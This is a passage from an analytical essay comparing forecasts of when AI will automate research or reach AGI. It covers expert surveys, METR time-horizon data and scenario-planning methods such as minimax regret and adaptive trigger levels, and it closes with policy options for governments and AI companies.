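| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |

Only the forecasts in the rows dated November 2026 can reflect METR's report. Karpathy, a well-known AI programmer, had changed his tone long before then. Twyman reports in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that Karpathy tried new coding agents in December 2025 and compared their effect on programming to a magnitude 9 earthquake. In saying this, he did not withdraw his forecast of a "decade", but that forecast is now old.

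Some leading sceptics give no date. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said in September that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In May, Marcus wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that he saw no reason to think AI was close to being fully general.

### The same survey, 56 years apart

The two AI Impacts dates, 2042 and 2098, come from the same survey. The gap is strange because jobs consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job.

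In the previous survey, the dates were 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses that survey and says that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts asked when occupations could be automated, not when employers would automate them. For the question about tasks, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the latest survey don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of what computers can do, while "every occupation" makes them think of nurses and judges.

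Changing the survey's wording moved the date by more than twice the 23-year gap between the AI Futures Project's date and the expert panel's. A survey date is therefore weaker evidence about AI than its precision suggests.

The way researchers analyse survey answers adds more uncertainty. Each respondent gives only a few years and probabilities, so researchers have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. Suppose half the respondents are certain of 2030 and the other half are certain of 2100. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance by every year in between, so one extra respondent could move the 50% date by 70 years. Real answers are less extreme, but the example shows why a single year is a poor summary of widely differing forecasts.

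### Conditions, old answers and inside information

The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. On that condition, the experts give a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60% for those years. If the overall chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but removing the condition does make the panel's date later.

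Surveys also go out of date. The year by which AI Impacts' respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The largest change followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. A survey taken today would probably give a date earlier than 2042, but the changes so far are too uneven to show how much earlier. Expert opinions also haven't always moved in one direction. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from the early 2010s that they reposted in 2025, already had a median date between 2040 and 2050.

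Some experts barely change their minds in a year of rapid progress. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate, on a ten-point scale, how much AI would affect society by 2040. The average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, moved its forecast dates by years within months.

People inside AI companies see unreleased models and internal data, and they tend to expect faster change. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from, so its survey probably includes too few of their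 staff.

Inside information may explain part of this difference, but people who already expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join an AI company. The evidence from inside the companies is also mixed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to the one METR used at Anthropic, found only a small increase in its rate of progress.

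### The feedback loop and the limits of today's methods

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts are the most directly comparable in the table, because they gave them for the same event and deadline, in the same month, after METR's report. Kokotajlo puts the chance at over 50% and Erdil at about 20%. They disagree mainly about how likely AI is to trigger explosive growth in its own capabilities. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed on. Both think either probability is high enough that society needs a serious plan.

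There is little evidence on the feedback loop because nobody has seen AI research in which AIs produce far more ideas than the available computing power can test. Alexander says progress could then fizzle out or "go vertical", and he doesn't think anyone knows which.

Christiano's case for a rapid speed-up starts from mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than there had been in the previous decade. He asks what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. He concedes that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but expects the money and attention going into it to help. The analogy makes a sudden jump easier to take seriously, but it gives no date. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally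 sounds the alarm*, says he has no quantitative model or set of comparable past events behind his estimate of the risk of an AI takeover.

Doubts about today's methods can also lead experts to forecast later dates. Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that models lacked the ability to learn on the job as people do. Companies were paying experts to build separate training exercises for web browsers, spreadsheets and other tools, and he reasoned that this would be pointless if models could soon learn these skills on their own. He also found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without the basic ability to learn on the job would discover how to provide it.

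Less than a year later, he expected superintelligence by 2030 because of recursive self-improvement. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still says that the missing ability makes models less productive. He has kept much of his criticism of current models but no longer thinks it rules out an early date.

Other researchers seem to combine these views. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026. About 52% said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, yet 66% said it already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 19 of the 103 must have given both answers. Believing that AGI needs a breakthrough therefore leads to a late date only if one also expects the breakthrough to take a long time.

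Adoption adds another delay, and people often confuse its date with the date of the technology. Alexander forecasts the two separately. His median for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034, and he gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years later. Adding the two figures gives a date in the mid-2040s. One person can therefore consistently expect AGI in 2034 and a transformed office economy ten years later.

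### Lining up 2027 and 2050

The expert panel's AGI is a much broader milestone than a superhuman AI researcher, so it is fairer to compare the panel's forecast with the AI Futures Project's forecast for AI that can automate all white-collar work.

| Step | AI Futures Project | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Published forecast | Superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 | AGI in 2050 |
| Use a similar milestone | 35–65% before 2028 | 2050 |
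| Drop the condition that AGI arrives before 2100 | 35–65% before 2028 | About 2057 |
| Allow a one-in-three chance of a slowdown that prevents it before 2028 | 23–43% before 2028 | About 2057 |
| Allow five years for panellists to agree that AGI exists | 23–43% before 2028 | About 2052 |

The one-in-three chance and the five years are assumptions, and both narrow the gap. The panel's cost limit can't explain much of the gap. If prices fall at the rate Epoch AI estimates, a system that cost 50 times as much as a person would meet the limit within about a year and a half.

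The two groups' probabilities still differ widely. The panel's overall chance of AGI is 20% by 2039, or by 2034 after allowing five years for agreement. The midpoint of the AI Futures Project's adjusted range is 33% before 2028. The AI Futures Project therefore gives a higher probability to the next 13 months than the panel gives to the next eight years.

The panel answered before METR published its report, so its experts might now give earlier dates. But if their dates shifted by three years, as Lifland's did for the superhuman researcher, most of the gap would remain. The two groups disagree about how AI will develop, and better definitions won't resolve that disagreement.

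### The strongest argument for slow change

The best-developed argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Faster invention doesn't remove the later delays. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power because their owners had to change the buildings' layout and the way people worked. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals, because people reasonably demand evidence that a system is safe.

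Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many jobs depend on knowledge nobody has written down. AI developers may be able to acquire it only by using their systems in the real world, as self-driving companies did over many years on the road. More intelligence won't help much with some other problems, such as predicting elections, because the outcomes depend too much on chance.

Evidence from 2026 supports parts of this. The tasks AI completes at OpenAI and Google are much shorter than benchmarks suggest, and agents failed to answer open-ended research questions. Marcus adds that much of the recent improvement may come from tools attached to the models, such as programs that run and check code. These tools help most in software and mathematics and may do little elsewhere. He also warns against assuming that exponential growth will continue indefinitely, since a baby that doubles its weight in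 four months won't keep doubling it at that rate.

Those who expect rapid change can accept much of this. Delays in hospitals and offices hardly affect an AI company that gives a new model to its own researchers before anyone else. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore arrive while most of the economy is still adopting much older systems. Alexander also thinks adoption could be quicker this time. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them, and AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure.

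Limits on spending and chip supply are reasons to expect slower growth by about 2030, though not a halt. Christiano agrees that the current pace of exponential growth can't last forever, but goes too far in saying there is "really no evidence" of a slowdown within the next four years.

The argument for slow change is convincing about how long AI will take to transform the whole economy. It is less convincing about AI research, where adoption is quick. The argument there depends mainly on models continuing to struggle with open-ended problems, which is harder to assume after the mathematical results of 2026.

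### How well the panels have predicted so far

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the best 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, lower than the four hours Naam reads from METR's chart. METR's figure was already close to the experts' forecast for the end of the year, with more than seven months left.

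An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months is a doubling roughly every seven months, so the experts in effect forecast that the old long-run trend would continue. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach a little over six hours by the end of December. METR has not added a later model to that chart, so nobody can properly score the forecast yet.

The same experts gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only one and a quarter doublings, over three to four years. Either they expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they didn't check whether their two answers were consistent.

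Forecasters have made larger mistakes in the same direction. Before AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, superforecasters gave that result a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

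People who took the AI Futures Project's 2025 survey did better. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they were about right on benchmarks, but underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Their median forecast for when AI would be better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. They had chosen to take part, so many of them probably already followed AI closely.

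These results are a reason to move the slower panels' dates earlier, but only somewhat. If the experts' whole forecast assumed a seven-month doubling time and the right figure was four months, their 24-year wait would shrink to about 14 years. That would move their date from 2050 to 2040, still far from 2027. Short-range questions mostly test whether people can extend a benchmark trend by a year. The long-range dates depend more on whether benchmark skills carry over to ordinary work and whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration, and a panel can be right about these even if it is wrong about next year's scores. One surprising model can also make many short-range forecasts wrong at once, so ten misses may not be ten separate pieces of evidence.

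### Who benefits from an early or a late date

Company leaders benefit when investors and recruits believe that extraordinary AI is close. The Economist, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), wrote that some of the grandest claims "may be made with at least one eye on marketing". But forecasts of danger can bring regulation. A company also takes a legal risk if it misleads investors, so Anthropic's statements in its stock market filings deserve somewhat more weight than an executive's prediction in an interview.

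Critics and safety organisations have incentives too. A writer who has argued for years that today's methods will hit a limit loses standing by admitting they were wrong, and newsletters attract subscribers by taking a clear side. Safety organisations depend partly on donors who worry about AI.

Many of the most alarmed forecasters also know each other well. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports that Cotra and Christiano are married and that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. Agreement within a small circle is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers, though none of this shows that anyone's forecast is wrong.

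It is more useful to ask whether a forecaster has made a claim that events could prove wrong. LeCun and Marcus set no deadline for their doubts, so events in any particular year can't prove them wrong. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Anyone can check both forecasts at the end of 2027.

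## How to choose a plan without agreed probabilities

Governments and companies often have to make decisions about AI before anyone knows which forecast is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. If leaders wait for good evidence, harm may come before they are ready, but if they act on thin evidence, they may adopt measures that don't help. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the report says progress until 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

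People who plan for climate change and floods have faced similar problems for decades. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes deep uncertainty as a situation in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely different outcomes are, or how good or bad those outcomes would be. All three apply to AI. Forecasters disagree about whether AI research can keep speeding itself up, their dates for human-level AI differ by decades, and a regulator may care more about a given harm than a company does.

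### Three plans in three worlds

Suppose a company is deciding when to rebuild its computer security and office work around much more capable AI. Such AI arrives within about two years in the fast world, in the early 2030s in the middle world, and in the 2040s in the slow world. The company can commit to the whole rebuild now, wait until other firms have done it, or act in stages, which means training a small team and fixing the worst security problems now, then completing the rebuild when AI reaches a level chosen in advance.

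The table shows invented costs in millions of dollars, including the damage from being unprepared and the money wasted by acting too early. The number in brackets is the regret, which is the plan's cost minus the cost of the best plan in that world.

| Plan | Fast world | Middle world | Slow world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 10 (0) | 30 (10) | 50 (50) | 50 |
| Wait | 100 (90) | 40 (20) | 0 (0) | 90 |
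| Act in stages | 35 (25) | 20 (0) | 15 (15) | 25 |

Acting in stages is the best plan only in the middle world, but it isn't disastrous in any of them. After METR's report on Anthropic, thezvi proposed two tests for AI plans. A plan fails the first if it assumes that nothing decisive will happen in 2027, and fails the second if it has no fallback in case nothing does. Waiting clearly fails the first test, and committing everything now does poorly on the second.

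### Averaging the forecasts

The standard method is to choose the plan with the lowest expected cost. For each plan, the company multiplies the cost in each world by that world's probability and adds up the results. If the probabilities are 30% for the fast world, 30% for the middle world and 40% for the slow world, the expected cost is 32 for committing, 42 for waiting and 22.5 for acting in stages.

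When forecasters disagree, the company can average their probabilities, giving more weight to those it trusts more. Suppose one forecaster gives the fast world 50% and another gives it 5%, and both give the middle world 30%. Their expected costs are:

| Plan | First forecaster (50% fast) | Second forecaster (5% fast) |
|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 24 | 42 |
| Wait | 62 | 17 |
| Act in stages | 26.5 | 17.5 |

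The first forecaster would commit and the second would wait, but each thinks acting in stages is only slightly worse than their own choice and far better than the other's. They can therefore agree on that plan while still disagreeing about AI. If the company takes a weighted average of the two forecasts, acting in stages has the lowest expected cost as long as the first forecaster gets between about 2% and 90% of the weight.

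If the middle world has a probability of 30%, acting in stages has the lowest expected cost for any fast-world probability from about 6% to 46%. If the company rules out the middle world, the range is 19% to 58%. The company only needs a reasonable belief that the true fast-world probability lies within the range, not an exact figure.

### Minimising the largest regret

In the early 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage described minimax regret, a rule that needs no probabilities. Under this rule, the planner chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. In the example, that plan is acting in stages, with a largest regret of 25, compared with 50 for committing and 90 for waiting.

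A simpler rule is to choose the plan with the lowest worst-case cost. But as Anderson and Zachary (2022) point out in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, one disastrous scenario can then determine the choice, even if all the plans cost nearly the same in it. Suppose the company adds a world with a severe financial crisis, in which committing costs 202, waiting 199 and acting in stages 201. The worst-case rule now selects waiting, which costs 2 less than acting in stages in the crisis but 65 more in the fast world. The regrets in the crisis are 3, 0 and 2, so minimax regret still selects acting in stages. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, also describes the worst-case rule as often too conservative.

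But under minimax regret, adding a plan that nobody would choose can change which of the other plans wins. Suppose acting in stages costs 55 in the fast world instead of 35. Its largest regret is then 45, still slightly below the 50 for committing. Then someone proposes a crash programme that costs 2 in the fast world, 60 in the middle one and 120 in the slow one. Nobody would choose it, because its largest regret is 120. But it lowers the best cost in the fast world from 10 to 2, which raises the largest regret of acting in stages to 53. That is more than the 50 for committing, so committing wins instead. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for a contract could exploit this. Expected cost doesn't have this problem, because adding a plan doesn't change the expected cost of the others.

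With the original costs, acting in stages is safe from this trick. It never costs more than 35, so its regret can't exceed 35 unless another plan makes a profit. A planner can check a recommendation for this weakness by adding a few extreme options and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

Minimax regret also gives a world with a 1% chance as much weight as one with a 60% chance, so the choice of scenarios matters a lot, and people who argued about probabilities may instead argue about which worlds to include in the table. Anderson and Zachary say that planners often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. They describe a compromise in which planners agree on a range of probabilities and compare each plan's worst expected cost within it. If the fast world has a probability between 5% and 50%, and the middle world still has 30%, the worst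 expected cost is 42 for committing, 62 for waiting and 26.5 for acting in stages.

People who agree about the probabilities may still choose different plans because they value the outcomes differently. In the example, anyone who considers losses in the fast world more than twice as bad as the same losses elsewhere would minimise their largest regret by committing now. Someone who thinks fast AI progress could do permanent damage can reasonably hold that view. No forecast can settle this disagreement, so it is better to discuss it openly than to adjust the probabilities to account for it.

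A climate study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), combines expected values with regret. It averages over the uncertain numbers within each of 100 model structures from the published literature, but gives no probabilities to the models themselves. It then chooses the policy whose largest regret across the models is smallest. Similarly, people planning for AI could average each plan's results within the AI Futures Model, Kwa's simpler model and a model of slow adoption, then compare regrets across the three without deciding which model is most likely to be right.

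### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

Three worlds are easy to understand but leave out most of what could happen. Lempert and colleagues proposed robust decision making, which uses a computer to test plans in hundreds to millions of scenarios. The goal is a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures and by the standards of people with different values. The computer searches for the scenarios in which a plan has the highest regret. People then decide whether these scenarios are plausible, improve the plan and run the search again.

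Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment in the 21st century. One policy, which required pollution per unit of economic output to stop rising after 2010, looked robust at first. A search from 500 random starting points produced 1,502 scenarios, and the researchers discarded 837 that had implausible population figures. In the worst of the remaining 665, cutting pollution in poorer countries cost about ten times as much as it had in the past, and the policy wrecked their economies.

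The researchers then added a safety valve, which relaxed the target if meeting it cost more than 1% of a region's economic output. The new policy did much better when growth was high and pollution was hard to cut, but another search found a future in which pollution grew unchecked and caused repeated epidemics. The worst regret the searches found fell from 13 percentage points to 8 on a measure of human and environmental well-being. A search like this rarely finds a perfect plan, but it shows planners in which futures their plan would do badly.

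For AI, planners could vary the doubling time, the gap between benchmarks and real work, the growth in computing power and the time their organisation needs to respond. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a LessWrong post, proposes generating thousands of scenarios in this way instead of preparing in detail for the one to three most likely. *Rebooting AI Governance* also argues for applying deep-uncertainty methods to AI.

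Most of the practical work on AI so far has relied more on discussion and judgement than on calculation. RAND ran 52 sessions of a two-hour crisis exercise, using nine scenarios involving AGI, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. Girven writes that the exercises aimed at preparedness rather than prediction. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports on a meeting where policymakers and experts looked for "no-regrets" actions the US government could take. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

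An action is literally "no-regret" only if no alternative would be better in any world. None of the three plans in the example meets that standard. People usually use the term for actions that are cheap and useful in every world, such as having staff who can test AI systems.

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models largely drafted under human direction, separates actions that are useful on any timeline from ones that make sense only on some. Technical expertise, testing capacity and international forums are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if timelines are short, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs only if they are long. The report recommends basing security measures on what AI has been shown to do, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen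 is a problem even before anyone sells it. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses, but governments need to set up the benefits and training programmes beforehand, which can take years.

### What waiting is worth

Waiting has a value that the table doesn't show, because a company that waits may learn which world it is in. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed this idea for business investments that are hard to reverse. A firm that can postpone such an investment holds something like a financial option, which it gives up when it invests. The investment therefore has to be worth more than its price, because the firm also loses the chance to learn more first.

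In the example, with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, acting in stages has an expected cost of 22.5. A company that knew in advance which world it was in could choose the best plan for that world, for an expected cost of 9. Perfect information would therefore be worth 13.5, which is the most the company should spend on better forecasts. A forecast that is only sometimes right would be worth less.

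Suppose instead that the company could put off all spending for six months and would then know which world it was in. Waiting would be the best choice if it added nothing to the company's costs, but it could be expensive in the fast world. It is worthwhile only if it adds less than 45 to the cost in that world. For the same reason, waiting makes sense for ordinary software, which a firm can buy in weeks, but is riskier for security work that takes a year.

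People who plan for floods and climate change try to keep their options open by preparing several routes. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) recommends setting a long-term vision, committing to short-term actions and creating a framework for later ones. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) adds the idea of an adaptation tipping point, where conditions have changed so much that an action no longer achieves its purpose. For example, a dike might be high enough for half a metre of sea-level rise but no more. Planners draw the possible routes like a metro map, on which each tipping point is a station where they have to change lines. They also choose signals to watch so that they know when to prepare for the change.

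This approach is useful for AI because a tipping point depends on conditions rather than dates. Two managers may disagree about whether AI will first be able to carry out a month-long hacking operation in 2027 or 2035, but agree that their current defences would be inadequate against one. They can base the plan on that ability without agreeing on a date.

### How early a trigger has to come

A plan that delays action until certain conditions are met has to set those conditions early enough to leave time for the response. The Dutch flood defence programme that followed a deadly flood took about half a century to complete, according to Climate Change Post. If work had started only when the sea reached the top of the old dikes, it would have finished decades too late. People planning for AI also have to allow time to respond, while the capabilities they are tracking double every few months.

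Suppose AI becomes a serious problem for an organisation when it can complete tasks of a certain length. If task length doubles every T months, it was half as long T months earlier. An organisation that needs L months to respond must therefore start when

trigger level = critical level × 2^(−L/T)

If the organisation needs twelve months to respond and the doubling time is four months, it has to start three doublings early, at one eighth of the critical level. If the doubling time is seven months, it can start at about 30% of that level.

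The table applies the formula to a critical level of one working month, or 167 hours, at 80% success.

| Time needed to respond | Start at, if T is 4 months | Start at, if T is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 59 hours | 92 hours |
| 12 months | 21 hours | 51 hours |
| 24 months | 2.6 hours | 16 hours |
| 36 months | 20 minutes | 4.7 hours |

METR put the 80% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at a little over three hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, an organisation that needs two years to respond should therefore have started already. One that needs three years should have started when the horizon was 20 minutes, which was METR's figure for o3 in April 2025. For slow responses, the right trigger may be so low that the practical advice is to start now.

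These figures apply to tasks like METR's. On real requests at OpenAI, the 80% horizon was only about 16 minutes in October 2026, so an organisation concerned with ordinary research work would have more time. It should use the same kind of measure for the trigger and the critical level, because comparing a benchmark result with a critical level based on real work would set off the trigger far too early.

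Misjudging the doubling time in either direction can do harm. If an organisation assumes seven months and the true figure is four, a trigger meant to give twelve months' warning gives less than seven. If it assumes four and the true figure is seven, the trigger gives 21 months' warning, and the organisation starts nine months too soon. When being late would do much more harm than being early, it is safer to assume the shorter doubling time.

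A trigger set using the current doubling time gives too little warning if each doubling comes faster than the last, even if that doubling time is correct. For example, a trigger at one eighth of the critical level gives 12 months of warning if every doubling takes 4 months, but only 10.8 months if the next three doublings take 4, 3.6 and 3.2 months.

The organisation should also count the time it takes to learn about a new model and approve the response. If that takes three months, the twelve-month response needs 15 months, and the trigger falls from one eighth of the critical level to about one thirteenth. Measurement errors matter too. METR's interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was too wide to say with confidence whether the model had crossed a 21-hour trigger. Using two or three separate signals would make the decision less dependent on one noisy estimate, though waiting for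 all of them to agree would add delay.

The best improvement may be to shorten the time the organisation needs to respond, for example by negotiating contracts in advance, deciding who has the authority to act, and practising the first steps. If the doubling time is four months, cutting the response time from twelve months to six raises the trigger from 12.5% to about 35% of the critical level. The organisation can then wait for stronger evidence and still respond in time.

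### How acting in stages can fail

If the trigger comes too late, the company can pay for early preparations and still suffer most of the damage. Acting in stages might then cost 90 in the fast world instead of 35.

| Plan | Fast world | Middle world | Slow world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 10 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Wait | 100 | 40 | 0 | 90 |
| Act in stages, but too late | 90 | 20 | 15 | 80 |

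Committing now has the smallest maximum regret, at 50. It beats acting in stages on this measure once acting in stages costs more than 60 in the fast world, because the maximum regret of acting in stages is then above 50. If the middle world has a 30% probability, acting in stages has the lowest expected cost only when the fast world's probability is between 18% and 24%, a far narrower range than before. A company that can't respond in time therefore shouldn't act in stages just because it sounds like a sensible compromise.

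People can also find reasons to dismiss a trigger once it is reached. RAND's 2026 report recommends concrete triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. But it warns against having them start a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and solved benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and the right response may depend on circumstances nobody foresaw.

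That is a good argument against automatic responses to a single test score, but it also shows how easily people get used to each new ability. Lempert and colleagues warn that leaders sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices or leave them to others. A reasonable compromise is to start the prepared action by default when the trigger is reached and require anyone who wants to stop it to give reasons in writing. The first steps should be cheap and easy to reverse, so that a false alarm does little harm.

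Companies can also manipulate the measurements behind a trigger. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public ranking, and that version differed substantially from the one it released. Meta wanted a high score, but a company would have a reason to want a low one if a high score would bring restrictions. Tests that an independent organisation keeps secret are harder to manipulate, and combining them with evidence from actual use also helps.

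Preparing for fast AI progress also has drawbacks if that progress never comes. According to RAND's 2026 report, badly designed early rules can favour large companies over start-ups, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research. Nobody can count the inventions that were never made, so these losses attract less attention than a visible disaster. RAND also notes that people can use a small chance of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending.

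If such hidden costs double the cost of acting in stages in the slow world of the original example, from 15 to 30, the plan's largest regret rises only from 25 to 30 and is still smaller than any other plan's. But acting in stages now has the lowest expected cost only when the probability of the fast world is about 16–38%, compared with 6–46% before. For someone who thinks the fast world has a 10% chance, waiting now has the lowest expected cost.

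All these calculations assume that the choice of plan doesn't affect how fast AI improves. This is reasonable for a hospital or a small firm, but not for a large government or a leading AI company. A government that expects rapid progress and spends heavily on AI to stay ahead may help bring that progress about, while negotiating a slowdown may prevent it. Forecasters would then have to estimate how likely rapid progress is under each plan, as well as overall.

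## What governments and AI companies can do

Most organisations can only prepare for AI progress, but governments and leading AI companies can also change how fast it happens. Some of their options take weeks and are easy to reverse, while others take years or would be hard to undo if the forecast behind them proved wrong.

| Action | Time involved | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish data on the pace | Weeks, if the company already collects the data | Publication can stop, but rivals keep what they learned |
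| Let outside evaluators in | 11 weeks for METR's study at Anthropic | Access can end at any time |
| Keep new models out of AI research for a while | 14 days at Anthropic, 60 to 90 days in its proposal for a law | Ends on its own |
| Pause training | Can start within days | Yes, but rivals may have moved ahead |
| Pass a law | Often a year or more before its duties apply | Slowly |
| Strengthen security | Probably a year or more | The money is gone, but most of the benefit remains |
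| Agree on a slowdown with other countries | Unknown, probably years | Any country can leave |

### Measurement, access and reporting

Publishing data on the pace of AI progress is the easiest step, because AI companies already collect much of it for their own use. OpenAI offered its perplexity series partly as a way to help companies pace development, according to thezvi. Such figures would be more useful if every company calculated them the same way and outsiders could check them.

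In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the promise but says neither company has fully kept it, because both want to protect their intellectual property. METR's separate study at Anthropic ran into the same problem when Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence. thezvi supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report, which could be quick because the report already exists.

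Anthropic proposed rules for AI developers in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator. A government agency could block dangerous models. The rules would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.

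A fixed computing threshold goes out of date quickly. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then after three years a company could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using only about 4 × 10²³, far below the threshold. Anthropic therefore proposes reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually basing them on what models can do.

thezvi also doubts that anyone can write reporting rules that a reluctant company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law SB 53 and keeps another for its own decisions. A reporting duty is still worth having, because a vague or evasive report at least gives regulators something to question.

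### Security

If an AI company improves its security too late, someone may steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and nobody can take them back. Improving security too early only wastes some money. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the weights.

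Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that all companies with AI able to automate research have security roughly at RAND's Security Level 4, the second highest of five levels. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if other companies don't. If such an upgrade takes two years and AI capabilities double every four months, a company has to start six doublings before it needs the protection, which for most leading companies probably means starting now.

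### Anthropic's threshold for two years of progress in one

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* also contains the clearest example so far of a trigger that AI progress has reached. This set of voluntary rules for limiting catastrophic risks links safeguards to what Anthropic's models can do. In the February 2026 version, one threshold was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve.

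The version in force since 8 July has two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", for which Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", compared with both the rate it would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". It must also be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering, and the trend, if it continued, must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

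By February, Anthropic was finding such thresholds hard to judge. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the equivalent threshold in its previous policy, but said that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR reviewed the company's February risk report and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but it based that conclusion on later evidence and considered Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

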